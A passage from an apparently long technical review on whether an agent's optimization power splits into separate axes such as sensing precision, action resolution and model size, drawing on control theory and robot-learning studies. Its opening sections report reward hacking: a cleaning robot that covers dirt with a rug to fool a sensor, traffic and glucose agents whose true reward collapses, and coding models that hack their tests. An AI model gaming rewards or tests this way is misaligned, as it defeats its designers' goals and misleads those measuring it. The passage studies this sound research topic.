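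That explains how the proxy reward could stay flat, but not why the true reward fell. The true reward can fall while the proxy stays flat only if some policies have nearly the same proxy reward but very different true rewards. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a simple example. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that do not look dirty to a cheap sensor, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Over 20 layouts, a scripted policy that used the rug averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while one that used the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

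When two policies earn such similar proxy rewards, the result depends on which one training finds first. Covering dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes several in sequence, and the network that Osei trained on the sensor's count learned to cover dirt and never made a delivery. Finer acceleration could have had a similar effect in traffic, by making a harmful policy easier to find without making it much more rewarding. This conjecture could be tested by looking at how the cars drove at each value of ε.

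Another possible explanation is that the agents had already reached the highest proxy reward available, so extra capability could not raise it. Later results on the same tasks make this harder to assume. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, had a language model write policies as short computer programs, test them and revise them. On the traffic and glucose tasks, these programs earned more reward than networks trained by a standard method within its training budget. On the COVID task, the language model needed less than a sixtieth as much practice in the simulator as the standard method. The training setup differed from Pan and colleagues', but the results suggest that standard training can stop well short of the best policy. An agent that cannot find the good policies available with its current actions may gain little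 from a finer set of actions.

The COVID experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sensor precision, because more testing also changes the epidemic itself. In Kompella and colleagues' simulator, the government can ask people who test positive to stay at home, so additional tests take infectious people out of circulation. When they tested everybody every day and quarantined the positive cases, the disease often died out. More testing should therefore have raised the proxy reward by making the epidemic easier to control, which makes the flat result more puzzling. A cleaner test would keep the number of tests fixed and add random error to the figures the agent receives.

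The slight fall in true reward in the COVID task could also be partly noise. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models to write code and recorded when at least half of the attempts in a training step were hacks. The timing varied considerably between runs with identical settings. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of five others, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. Traffic and COVID policies may vary less between runs, but small differences between a few training runs deserve caution.

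### Later work on the same tasks

The traffic, COVID and glucose tasks have become common test beds for reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* trained agents on a proxy reward in all three, with five random seeds each, and the true reward collapsed every time. In traffic, self-driving cars that imitated human drivers had a true reward of −2,280. Training on average speed lowered it to −57,380, while training directly on the true reward raised it to −930.

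The glucose result in *Correlated Proxies* only loosely replicates Pan and colleagues' result, because the two rewards are nearly swapped. Pan and colleagues trained the agent to protect the patient's health and treated cost as the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, the agent trains on a reward that prioritizes saving money on insulin, and the true reward is the patient's health. Both count as hacking because the label depends on what the designers say they care about, but many people would be much more worried by the second.

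*Correlated Proxies* also tested a remedy that penalized the agent for reaching situations a safe reference policy would rarely reach. In traffic, this raised the true reward from −57,380 to −1,150, better than the human-like cars managed, without changing the agent's sensors or available actions. The penalty made some policies unattractive that the agent could otherwise have settled on. So if optimization power is the effective search space of policies, it depends on the training objective as well as the four axes.

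Other extensions also focus on remedies. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation to the proxy. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with the penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, kept the flawed proxy and learned a correction to it from preferences between pairs of runs. This took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, which suggests that some of these proxies are wrong in only a few situations. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the same three tasks to test ways of writing the reward in the first place.

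These papers confirm that the tasks produce reward hacking, but they do not replicate the work on the four axes, because they vary the reward or the training method rather than the network's size, the resolution of its actions or the rate of testing.

Researchers have studied model size more, mostly in language models, with mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a threshold-like pattern across coding models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas *SpecBench* (2026) reports smaller hacking gaps in more capable coding models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring an effect of size from comparisons between different models, because they also differ in training, prompting and architecture. Pan and colleagues avoid that problem by changing one thing at a time.

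### Combinations the study left out

Changing one thing at a time cannot show whether the axes are separate. Suppose an agent with a small network and coarse actions earns a true reward of 100. A larger network alone lowers this to 90, and finer actions alone lower it to 95. These results don't determine what an agent with both changes would score. If the two effects are independent, it should score about 85. If it scores 40, the changes are far more harmful together than either suggests alone, and if it scores 90, finer actions have no further effect once the network is large.

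Pan and colleagues did not vary any two axes together. Four axes with two levels each give 16 possible agents, and changing one axis at a time from a single starting agent covers five of them. For example, they tested finer actions at only one network size, so their result doesn't show whether a much smaller network would have responded the same way. Their experiments show that engineers can vary the axes separately, but it is still an assumption that the effects are separate too.

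Deng and colleagues came closest to testing that assumption. They fitted a simple simulator to ten training runs of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict how soon a model with 4 billion parameters would start hacking under eight different training setups. The simulator needed a sample of the larger model's behaviour before training, but it reused what it had learned from the smaller model about how hacking spreads. Its predicted ranking of the eight setups had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. If the effect of a training setup depended heavily on model size, the predictions should not have been this accurate. Size and training procedure may therefore be roughly separable in that setting, though the study covered only two sizes and did not vary what the models could observe or how finely they could act.

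## The view that the axes interact

On the interaction view, the value of a better sensor depends on what the agent can do with the readings, and the value of a finer actuator depends on how well the agent knows which setting to choose. Most of the support for this view is mathematical, and much of it comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems with feedback.

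A small game shows the basic effect. In each round, a disturbance takes one of eight equally likely values, from 0 to 7. The agent gets a reading of it and picks a setting. The outcome is the disturbance plus the setting, modulo 8, so the count wraps from 7 to 0. The agent tries to make the outcome as predictable as possible. If it does nothing, there are eight equally likely outcomes, or 3 bits of uncertainty.

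Suppose the sensor distinguishes only two groups, 0 to 3 and 4 to 7, and the actuator can add only 0 or 4. The agent adds 4 whenever the disturbance is in the upper group, which turns 4, 5, 6 and 7 into 0, 1, 2 and 3. Four outcomes remain, so the agent has removed 1 bit. A perfect sensor alone would not help, because adding 0 or 4 to a disturbance of 1 can only give 1 or 5. An actuator with all eight settings alone would not help either, because the agent could not tell which of the four values in a group it faced. With both upgrades, the agent can make the outcome 0 every time and remove all 3 bits.

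If the sensor distinguishes m groups and the actuator has k settings, with both numbers powers of two and the groups well matched to the settings, then:

bits removed = min(log₂ m, log₂ k)

| Bits removed | 1 setting | 2 settings | 4 settings | 8 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 groups | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Whichever an agent has fewer of, sensor groups or actuator settings, limits its optimization power. An agent with two of each gains nothing from adding two more groups or two more settings alone, but it gains one bit from adding both.

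The match between sensor and actuator matters as much as the number of groups the sensor distinguishes and the number of settings the actuator has. Suppose a sensor sorts disturbances into two groups, odd and even. With the settings 0 and 4, it removes no entropy, because all eight outcomes stay equally likely. With the settings 0 and 1, the agent can add 1 to every odd disturbance, and the same sensor removes 1 bit.

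### Requisite variety

The game is an instance of the law of requisite variety, which comes from Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Variety is the number of distinct possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. The law assumes that if the agent makes the same response to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes. Each outcome can then absorb at most one disturbance per response. With 8 disturbances and 2 responses, an outcome can absorb two disturbances, so at least four outcomes must remain. In logarithms:

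variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* quotes the law's slogan, "only variety can destroy variety", and subtracts one more term for buffering, which is whatever the system absorbs without any response. In a heated house, thick walls reduce the effect of a cold night, so the controller needs fewer distinct responses to deal with the rest.

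Ashby's basic argument assumes that the agent sees the disturbance perfectly, so only the actuator limits its responses. A poor sensor also limits the number of responses. Kawan and Yüksel (2019) explain in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* that a controller with n bits of information can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ different control inputs. Under any fixed rule, an agent with a one-bit sensor and a thousand actuator settings will use at most two of those settings. The variety of responses is therefore at most the smaller of m and k, which is why the formula takes their minimum.

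The law gives only a lower bound on the remaining variety. For example, the odd-even sensor with settings 0 and 4 has enough variety to remove one bit but removes none.

### What a bit of sensing can buy

Requisite variety counts outcomes regardless of how likely they are. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that takes probability into account. They measure uncertainty by entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the possible states, where p is the probability of each state. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, and a certain state has an entropy of 0.

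Their theorem compares a blind controller, which acts without looking, with one that first takes a reading C of the state X. The information in the reading, written I(X;C), is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the state. The theorem is:

entropy removed with sensing ≤ the most that blind control can remove + I(X;C)

Each bit of sensing therefore buys at most one extra bit of order.

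In their simplest example, the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it with a NOT gate. A controller that can't read the bit can't reduce its entropy, because the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a flip. A controller that reads the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so the bit always ends at 0. One bit of sensing then removes one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

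Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once the controller has its reading, it is equivalent to a blind controller that faces a narrower range of states. There is a maximum amount of entropy that blind control can remove from any starting distribution, so for each reading, the final entropy is at least the initial state's entropy given that reading, minus this maximum. Not knowing the reading can't reduce uncertainty about the final state, so the final entropy without the reading is at least the average of these lower bounds over all readings. Subtracting that average from the initial entropy gives the theorem.

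The blind term in the theorem is the most that blind control could remove from any starting distribution, which may be more than it can remove from the actual one. Suppose a system has four equally likely states, 0 to 3. Action A sends states 0 and 1 to 0 and leaves 2 and 3 alone. Action B sends 2 and 3 to 0, and moves 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. Either action, taken blindly, removes half a bit. With a one-bit sensor that distinguishes the lower pair of states from the upper pair, the controller can always choose the action that sends the system to 0. This removes 2 bits, a bit and a half more than blind control. The theorem still holds, because blind action A would remove a whole bit if the system started in 0 or 1 with equal chances, and 1 + 1 = 2. But when a controller is compared with and without its sensor from the same starting distribution, one bit of sensing can add more than one bit of control.

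The theorem also shows how a strong actuator can make a sensor worthless. If the controller of the single bit had a reset button that always set the bit to 0, it could remove all the uncertainty without a sensor. Sensing is most useful when the actions only rearrange the possibilities, as flipping a bit does.

In their second example, the state is a position along a line, the sensor reports which cell of a grid it falls in, and the actuator can shift it by any distance. If a room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in an 8 °C range and the cells are 1 °C wide, the sensor supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The controller shifts the temperature by the distance from the middle of the reported cell to the target, which leaves an error spread over 1 °C. Halving the cell width gives one more bit. But if the actuator could shift the temperature only in steps of 2 °C, the error would be spread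 over at least 2 °C, and the controller could remove at most 2 bits of uncertainty with either sensor.

Some information may also go to waste. Suppose the single bit is already 0 with probability 0.9, and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. Its reading carries about 0.21 bits of information about the bit. If the controller flips the bit whenever the sensor reports a 1, the bit still ends at 0 with probability 0.9, so the controller has not reduced the bit's entropy.

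Entropy, like Yudkowsky's bits, does not measure how good the outcome is. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the NOT-gate controller reaches the limit with either a perfect sensor or one that is always wrong. With the second sensor, the bit always ends at 1, so the final state is completely predictable but wrong.

### A password and a million bits

John Wentworth conjectured a similar limit on steering, in which observing a certain number of bits would let an agent perform at most that many extra bits of optimization. To measure optimization, he gave the agent a random goal and had it observe something about the world, then act to produce an outcome. The more someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone, the more the agent has steered. Its score is the largest amount of information, in bits, that any strategy can pass from goal to outcome.

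The NOT-gate example fits the conjecture, because observing one bit adds one bit of steering. An agent that can't see the bit can't make the bit's final value depend on the goal, so it scores 0, while an agent that reads the bit can produce whichever value the goal calls for, so it scores 1.

A locked channel is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose an agent can send a million-bit message, but only by supplying the right 50-bit password. Otherwise the outcome is 0. An agent that has to guess succeeds about once in a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) attempts, so it passes roughly a billionth of a bit on average, while an agent that has seen the password passes a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds almost a million bits of steering, and the average doubles with each bit observed.

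A milder lock shows the same effect with a single observed bit. The agent picks a 20-bit number, and the outcome is that number if its last bit matches a hidden bit, and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the hidden bit can always match it and choose the other 19 bits freely, so its score is about 19 bits. An agent that can't see it gets 0 about half the time and scores about 10 bits, so observing one bit adds about nine bits of steering.

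Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds because it concerns removing disorder, while Wentworth's conjecture concerns choosing among outcomes. An agent that wants to produce a particular million-bit message but lacks the password almost always gets 0, so the outcome is nearly certain and its entropy is less than a ten-trillionth of a bit. With the password, the agent gets its chosen message, and the entropy is 0. The password therefore removes almost no disorder, but it raises the number of outcomes the agent can reliably bring about from one to 2 to the power of a million. The conjecture looked plausible because the two quantities happen to be equal in the NOT-gate example.

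The lock is an artificial example, since most of nature does not respond to a secret gesture, and the password is valuable only because somebody has already built a million-bit channel behind it. The agent also needs to know how the lock works, which may take many more bits than the password itself. But people do build locks, including those on bank accounts and computer systems. The example also still supports the interaction view, because the value of the same improvement in what an agent can do depends on what the agent can see. Widening the channel from one million bits to two million adds a million bits of steering for an agent with the password and about a billionth of a bit for an agent without it.

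### Counting policies

Pan and colleagues define optimization power by the policies available to an agent, so counting policies is a third way to look for interaction. An agent with k actions and m readings has kᵐ policies, or m × log₂ k in bits. With 4 actions and 8 readings, it has 4⁸ = 65,536 policies, which is 16 bits. Doubling the actions gives 8⁸ policies, or 24 bits, while doubling the readings instead gives 4¹⁶, or 32 bits.

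Better sensing therefore enlarges the set of policies faster than finer action does when an agent has more than two actions. With exactly two, the gains are equal, and with only one, there is a single policy however good the sensor is. Because the two numbers multiply, the gain from upgrading one side always depends on the other.

A larger set of policies need not contain a better one. In the game with eight disturbances, an agent with 8 readings and 4 well-chosen settings has 16 bits of policies and removes 2 bits of uncertainty. Doubling its settings raises these figures to 24 and 3 bits. Doubling its readings instead raises the policy count further, to 32 bits, but the agent still removes only 2 bits of uncertainty because there are only eight disturbances to tell apart.

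The count also includes policies that the agent may be unable to store or find. A network cannot represent more policies than its parameters have combinations of values. A camera with 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible readings, so a full table assigning one of four actions to each reading would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ bits. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits, enough for only a tiny fraction of the possible tables. Adding a pixel doubles the size of the table but does not raise the network's limit. The extra pixel may still allow a better policy among those the network can represent, but the count does not measure that benefit.

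Search time sets another limit. Suppose a developer can test a million policies a day and learns only how well each one does overall. Testing every policy takes about an hour and a half for the 16-bit agent, 17 days for the agent with twice the actions, and almost 12 years for the one with twice the readings. If search time is fixed, the developer could end up with a worse policy after improving the sensor, because the search would cover a much smaller share of the possible policies.

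Real training usually needs fewer tests. If each action earns its own reward, and that reward depends only on the action and the current reading, the developer can find the best action for each reading separately. The original agent then needs 8 × 4 = 32 tests, and either upgrade raises this to 64. How much extra search a better sensor requires therefore depends on the feedback the agent gets in training.

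### Keeping an unstable system in place

The examples so far last only one step. Some systems, such as a broom balanced on a palm, drift further from their target at every step unless someone corrects them. The data-rate theorem gives the least information a controller needs to keep such a system under control.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study a system with a single number as its state:

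next state = a × state + noise − control

The target is 0, and the gain a is at least 1, so errors do not shrink by themselves. At each step the controller receives one of M possible messages about the state and can choose any control. Kostina and colleagues prove that the smallest M that keeps the state from growing without limit is ⌊a⌋ + 1, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number. If the gain is at least 1 but less than 2, two messages are enough, which is one bit per step.

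Suppose a system multiplies its state by 1.5 at each step, and noise then shifts the state by at most 1 in either direction. The controller knows that the state is between −4 and 4, and the sensor reports only whether it is positive or negative. If it is positive, the state is between 0 and 4, and the system stretches this range to 0 to 6. The controller subtracts 3, which leaves −3 to 3, and the noise widens the range to −4 to 4 again. If the state is negative, the controller adds 3 instead. One bit per step therefore holds the state within 4 of the target indefinitely. Without a sensor, the possible range would grow from ±4 to ±7, then to ±11.5, and so on.

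With a gain of 2.5, one bit is no longer enough. One bit can only halve the range of possible states, and the system then multiplies that range by 2.5, so the uncertainty grows at every step. The controller needs at least three possible messages per step. If the noise has no fixed maximum, a rare large shock can push the state outside the expected range. Kostina and colleagues occasionally use a bit to check whether the state is still inside. If it isn't, the controller waits while the sensor searches ever wider ranges.

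Returns from more precise sensing diminish quickly after that. With a gain of 1.5 and M equally spaced levels, the guaranteed distance from the target is 1 ÷ (1 − 1.5/M). The first bit cuts this distance from unlimited to 4, the second to 1.6 and the third to about 1.23. Even a perfect sensor could not reduce it below 1, because the noise arrives after the controller has acted.

A coarse actuator imposes the same limit as a coarse sensor. If the actuator has only two settings, no sensor can guarantee a distance below 4. Each setting works only for the states it brings back inside the range, and with a gain of 1.5, two settings together can't cover a narrower range. A system with a one-bit sensor and a perfect actuator therefore has the same best guarantee as one with a perfect sensor and a two-setting actuator. Upgrading the better part can't improve that guarantee in either system.

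The general theorem covers systems that can drift in several directions at once. The controller must receive, on average, more bits per step than the sum of log₂ of the gains in the unstable directions. For gains of 1.5 and 3, this is about 2.17 bits. Silva, Derpich and colleagues (2014), in *A Characterization of the Minimal Average Data Rate*, note that with noise, control becomes arbitrarily poor as the data rate approaches this minimum, whatever the design. The one-bit controller, for example, can hold the state only within 20 of the target at a gain of 1.9, and only within 200 at a gain of 1.99.

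A system that settles down by itself needs no sensor information to stay stable, so its minimum rate is zero. A heated house is an example, because a room that is too warm loses heat faster. A bad thermometer makes the house less comfortable, whereas a balancing robot with a bad enough sensor falls over. The value of the first few bits of sensing therefore depends on the system being controlled as well as on the rest of the agent.

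### Designing the two halves apart

The strongest theoretical support for separate axes also comes from control theory, in the separation principle for linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. In this setting the system and the sensor are linear, the noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the penalty for errors is quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples the penalty. The best controller then has two parts. An estimator combines the noisy readings into a best guess of the state, and a control rule acts on this guess as if it were true.

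Engineers can design the control rule and the estimator independently. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists what each depends on. The control rule depends on how the system moves, how it responds to the actuator and what the designers care about. The estimator depends on how the system moves, what the sensor measures and how much noise there is. A team that installs a better thermometer has to redesign the estimator but can keep the control rule.

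The controller knows its own actions, so when it shifts the state by 3, the estimator shifts its guess by 3 as well, and the error in the guess stays the same. No action can make the estimate better or worse, so the controller has no reason to act in order to learn. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) explains that this is hard to prove rigorously because the proof must rule out a nonlinear controller that extracts more information from the data, a possibility that early treatments overlooked.

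Even when sensing and control can be designed separately, the value of a more precise sensor can depend on how expensive it is to act. Suppose a room's temperature error has a variance of 4, and a thermometer lets the controller estimate that error with a remaining variance of s. The controller makes one correction, and its loss is the square of the final temperature error plus q times the square of the correction, where q reflects how expensive heating is. Whichever thermometer is used, the best correction is the estimated error divided by 1 + q, in the opposite direction. The average loss is then (4q + s) ÷ (1 + q). If heating is free, a thermometer that lowers s from 2 to 1 reduces the average loss by 1. If q is 3, the same thermometer reduces it by only 0.25, because the controller makes smaller corrections and so makes less use of the estimate.

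### How coarse sensors and actuators break the separation

The principle can fail when the sensor rounds its readings. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) gives an example in which the sensor reports only whether the state is below −1.6, between −1.6 and 1.6, or above 1.6. The state starts at 2, and the controller makes one correction, gets a reading and makes another. The standard rule would move the state to about 0.67 on average, where the next reading would fall in the middle range about 91% of the time and so give the controller little information. Leaving the state near 1.6 adds about 0.03 to the rest of the controller's penalty, but it makes the next reading far more informative, which cuts the penalty from estimation error by about 0.15. The best first action therefore depends on where the sensor's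 boundaries are, because it is chosen partly to make the next reading informative.

Rabi and colleagues prove that separation holds despite rounding if the designer can freely choose both the control rule and the sensor's boundaries at every step. The boundaries can then follow the state wherever the controller moves it, so no action makes the next reading more informative than another. *Optimal Controller Synthesis and Dynamic Quantizer Switching for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems* (2020) reports that early studies of rounded signals found no separation, and that later work designed rounding schemes that restore it.

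The separation also fails when the actuator is coarse, even if the sensor's boundaries are free to move. Rabi and colleagues give another example in which the actuator has only three controls: −1, 0 and 1. With the costs they use, the best final action is 0 whenever the estimate is between −1 and 1. Mistaking 0.9 for 1.1 would therefore change that action, but mistaking 0.2 for 0.6 would not. The sensor should be most precise where the controller's decision changes, so the best sensor depends on the actuator's settings. Pan and colleagues impose the same kind of restriction when they round each car's acceleration, so the separation principle gives no reason to expect finer acceleration to have the same effect for cars with better or worse sensors.

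Separation also fails if the agent's actions affect how well its sensor works, as when a robot's arm blocks its own camera. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, study sensors whose sensitivity depends on the control. Suppose the reading is (1 + 0.5u) times the state, plus noise, where u is the control. If the standard rule sets u to −2, the state is multiplied by zero and the reading is pure noise. They prove that in such a case, if the sensor is otherwise precise enough, the standard action is locally the worst choice. A small change in either direction would do better, because it would give the controller some information about the state before its next move. In their simulations, the standard rule was still best when its actions stayed far from values that blind the sensor. *Learning and Control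 Beyond Linearity* (2026) adds that a common repair, which recalculates a linear approximation around the latest estimate, produces the same flawed controller.

### When the axes separate

A designer can treat sensing and acting as separate problems when the system responds linearly, the cost is quadratic, the actuator can take any value, and the agent's actions do not affect the accuracy of its estimates. The last condition holds for a linear sensor with fixed noise and for a rounding sensor whose boundaries the designer can move freely. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the special rounding schemes sometimes allow separate design without meeting all of them.

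For optimization power, it matters more whether the gains separate, meaning that an upgrade on one axis adds the same amount at every level of the other. They separate if the sensor and the actuator serve unconnected parts of a task. They also separate in the one-correction thermometer example if the actuator's imprecision is random noise added to the correction, because that noise adds the same variance to the final temperature error whichever thermometer is used. If the example is extended to many steps, the gains no longer separate, because noise from earlier actions makes the state harder to predict and a good sensor more valuable.

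In the game with eight disturbances, the gains from the sensor and the actuator never separate over the whole table, but they can appear separate from a single starting point. A researcher who upgrades one component at a time will find that only the actuator matters if the agent starts with eight sensor groups and two actuator settings, and that only the sensor matters if it starts with two groups and eight settings. Each result is correct for the agent tested but doesn't hold for the other.

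## Whether finer control makes an agent more capable

If optimization power is one quantity, finer control should help only when it lets the agent reach better outcomes, and an agent with coarse controls can often compensate by acting faster or planning better. If optimization power has independent components, finer control should add about the same capability regardless of the agent's network and training. If the components interact, the gain depends on the rest of the agent and may be zero.

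A finer set of actions that includes all the coarse ones can't lower the best result an agent could achieve. In robot experiments, though, finer steps sometimes lower performance, probably because of how agents learn.

### Robots that use only full force

Robot-learning methods usually let a controller apply any force between full reverse and full forward. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, tried the coarsest alternative, a "bang-bang" controller that can apply only full reverse or full forward at each joint. They trained both kinds of controller with four learning algorithms on simulated tasks, such as making a cheetah run, a humanoid walk or a cart balance a pole. The bang-bang controllers generally did as well as the continuous ones. After training, many of the continuous controllers also applied mostly extreme forces.

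A bang-bang controller might do well only because large random forces are a good way to explore. To reduce the role of exploration, Seyde and colleagues had new controllers copy trained continuous ones. The bang-bang copies did surprisingly well on every task except the humanoid, so two forces per joint were usually enough to reproduce most of what the continuous controllers had learned.

Optimal control theory explains why. Let a be the force at some moment, and let k be the future reward gained per unit of forward force. If force costs nothing, the controller should maximize k × a, which is always largest at one end of the range. A cost on force can change the answer:

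| Cost of force | Best force when k = 0.6 | Best force when k = 1.5 | Best force when k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to its size | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to its square | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |

With a squared penalty and k = 0.6, a continuous controller gains 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.09 from its best action, while a bang-bang controller loses at least 0.4. The argument assumes that force has a linear effect on the motion and that the controller can switch at any instant. Simulated robots choose actions often enough to nearly meet the second assumption.

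The cart showed the same effect. In one version of the task, the reward penalized large forces. The bang-bang controller swung the pole up and kept it balanced, but it incurred the penalty at every step because it could not push gently. The continuous controller used large forces for the swing and almost none afterwards.

Coarse control therefore did not stop the cart from reaching its goal, but staying there took more control effort. Real robots use energy and wear out, so a benchmark that ignores both understates the value of fine control. However, adding a penalty for force can discourage a continuous controller from exploring while it learns.

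### From 21 force settings to 1,001

A designer can choose an option between two forces and a continuous range by dividing each joint's range into any number of equally spaced settings, usually called bins. *RN-D* (Bian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers with 41 bins per joint on 20 simulated walking and object-handling tasks. Averaged over each group of tasks, these controllers beat continuous ones and matched the best alternative with less practice, by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.9.

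They then varied the number of bins from 21 to 1,001 on two tasks. For a humanoid with 17 controls, the average score fell as the number of bins grew. For a robot arm stacking one cube on another, success held up with small and moderate numbers of bins but dropped sharply with more than 100 bins.

The decline happened because training failed to find a policy as good as one the controller could already have carried out. With forces from −1 to 1, 21 bins are 0.1 apart, 41 bins are 0.05 apart and 1,001 bins are 0.002 apart. Every force in the two coarser sets is also in the finest one, so a controller with 1,001 bins loses no useful actions and could copy any policy that uses 21 or 41.

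Computing time does not explain the decline either. Training the humanoid took 0.76 hours with 11 bins, 1.74 hours with 41, and just under two hours with 61 or more. Bian and colleagues suggest that very fine bins require the network to make finer distinctions than it can represent or learn.

Bins also change how a controller learns, which makes it harder to interpret comparisons with continuous control. A continuous controller usually learns an average force and a spread around it. As the spread narrows, the training signal gets noisier, and its variance can grow a hundredfold if the spread falls from 1 to 0.1. With bins, the variance can't exceed a fixed limit. When Bian and colleagues kept the bins but trained the controller as though it were continuous, most of the advantage disappeared. The success of 41 bins is therefore mainly evidence for a better training method rather than for larger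 steps.

That ceiling barely changes with the number of bins. In units of the squared reward, it is about 0.95 per joint for 21 bins and 0.999 for 1,001, so it can't explain the sharp drop in cube-stacking.

The effect of extra bins also depended on the network. With a plain network, performance generally declined mildly as bins were added, and success at stacking cubes fell at a fairly steady rate each time the number of bins doubled. The improved network performed well up to about 100 bins, after which its performance dropped sharply. This fits the interaction view better than the separate-axes view. Bian and colleagues also widened the improved network, which sped up learning, but they did not vary its width and the number of bins together. A much larger network might make better use of 1,001 bins.

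Some developers now use different numbers of bins at different stages of training. In *Dynin-Robotics*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on about 1.33 million recorded robot runs, using 256 bins per action channel. They then chose the number of bins separately for each task they adapted the model to.

### Precision and coordination

In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (October 2026) compared binned and continuous actions in robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Their main models take camera images and an instruction as input and plan 24 steps at a time. Each step has seven numbers, for the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. The binned versions divide the range of each number into 512 parts.

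Yi and colleagues also varied how the model produces a plan. It can write out the whole plan in one pass, or it can start from a random plan and refine it repeatedly. These are the results on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, for models that give target hand positions relative to where the hand is when they make the plan:

| Method | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Continuous, one pass | 38.8% |
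| Binned, one pass | 49.2% |
| Continuous, repeated refinement | 52.7% |
| Binned, repeated refinement | 53.9% |

The one-pass binned model reached 49.2% only with guidance, which compares the model's prediction with one made without the images and instruction, then exaggerates the difference. Without guidance it scored 27.1%, well below the continuous model. Guidance sharpens a probability distribution, so it could not be used on the one-pass continuous model, which outputs a single plan.

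Guidance raised the binned model's success rate by 22 percentage points, but it almost never reduced the error in hand position by more than a millimetre. If rounding had been holding the model back, guidance should have helped by making its movements more accurate. Across all four methods, those that predicted the demonstrated actions more accurately did not consistently succeed more often.

The bigger problem was coordinating the numbers in a plan. Suppose a robot can reach past a cup on either side. For the early steps, the model gives "left" a probability of 55%, and for the later steps it gives "right" 52%. If it picks the likeliest option for each step separately, the hand starts on the left and then cuts across into the cup. Repeated refinement lets the model adjust later choices to fit earlier ones, and it cut these conflicts to less than a fifth of their previous number.

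These results are about bins that are already very fine. Dividing a hand's 50-centimetre range of movement into 512 bins, for example, gives steps of about a millimetre. Steps smaller than that barely improved performance on these tasks, but steps of several centimetres might still reduce it a lot.

Other evidence on this question is mixed. Yi and colleagues cite an earlier robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, that succeeded 95.3% of the time with continuous actions and 90.2% with actions divided into bins and predicted all at once. They also cite OpenAI's robot hand Dactyl, which worked with only 11 bins per action coordinate.

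### A finer grid for delicate tasks

Some tasks seem to need smaller steps. *Bimanual Robot Manipulation via Multi-Agent In-Context Learning* (Palma, Spinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model to control two robot arms without training it for the job. The model reads ten demonstrations as lists of numbers, then writes the positions the hands should move to. The positions lie on a grid with points about a centimetre apart, and rotations come in steps of 5 degrees.

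Four of the 13 tasks had especially low success rates and required precise movements. Palma and colleagues tried them again with half-centimetre spacing and steps of 2.5 degrees:

| Task | Coarser grid | Finer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a laptop | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| Straighten a rope | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Take a tray from an oven | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Put an item in a drawer | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| Average | 36.5% | 39.3% |

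The measured gain, about 2.8 percentage points, is small enough to be chance. The finer grid had 100 attempts per task and the coarser one had 300, so random variation alone would give the difference between the averages a standard error of about 2.8 points.

The test does not isolate control either, because the finer grid also applied to the object positions the model received. The laptop result could come from more precise information about the laptop's position, more precise hand placement, or both. In the game with eight disturbances described earlier, improving only sensing or only control could achieve nothing, so a fair test would need all four combinations of coarse or fine sensing with coarse or fine control.

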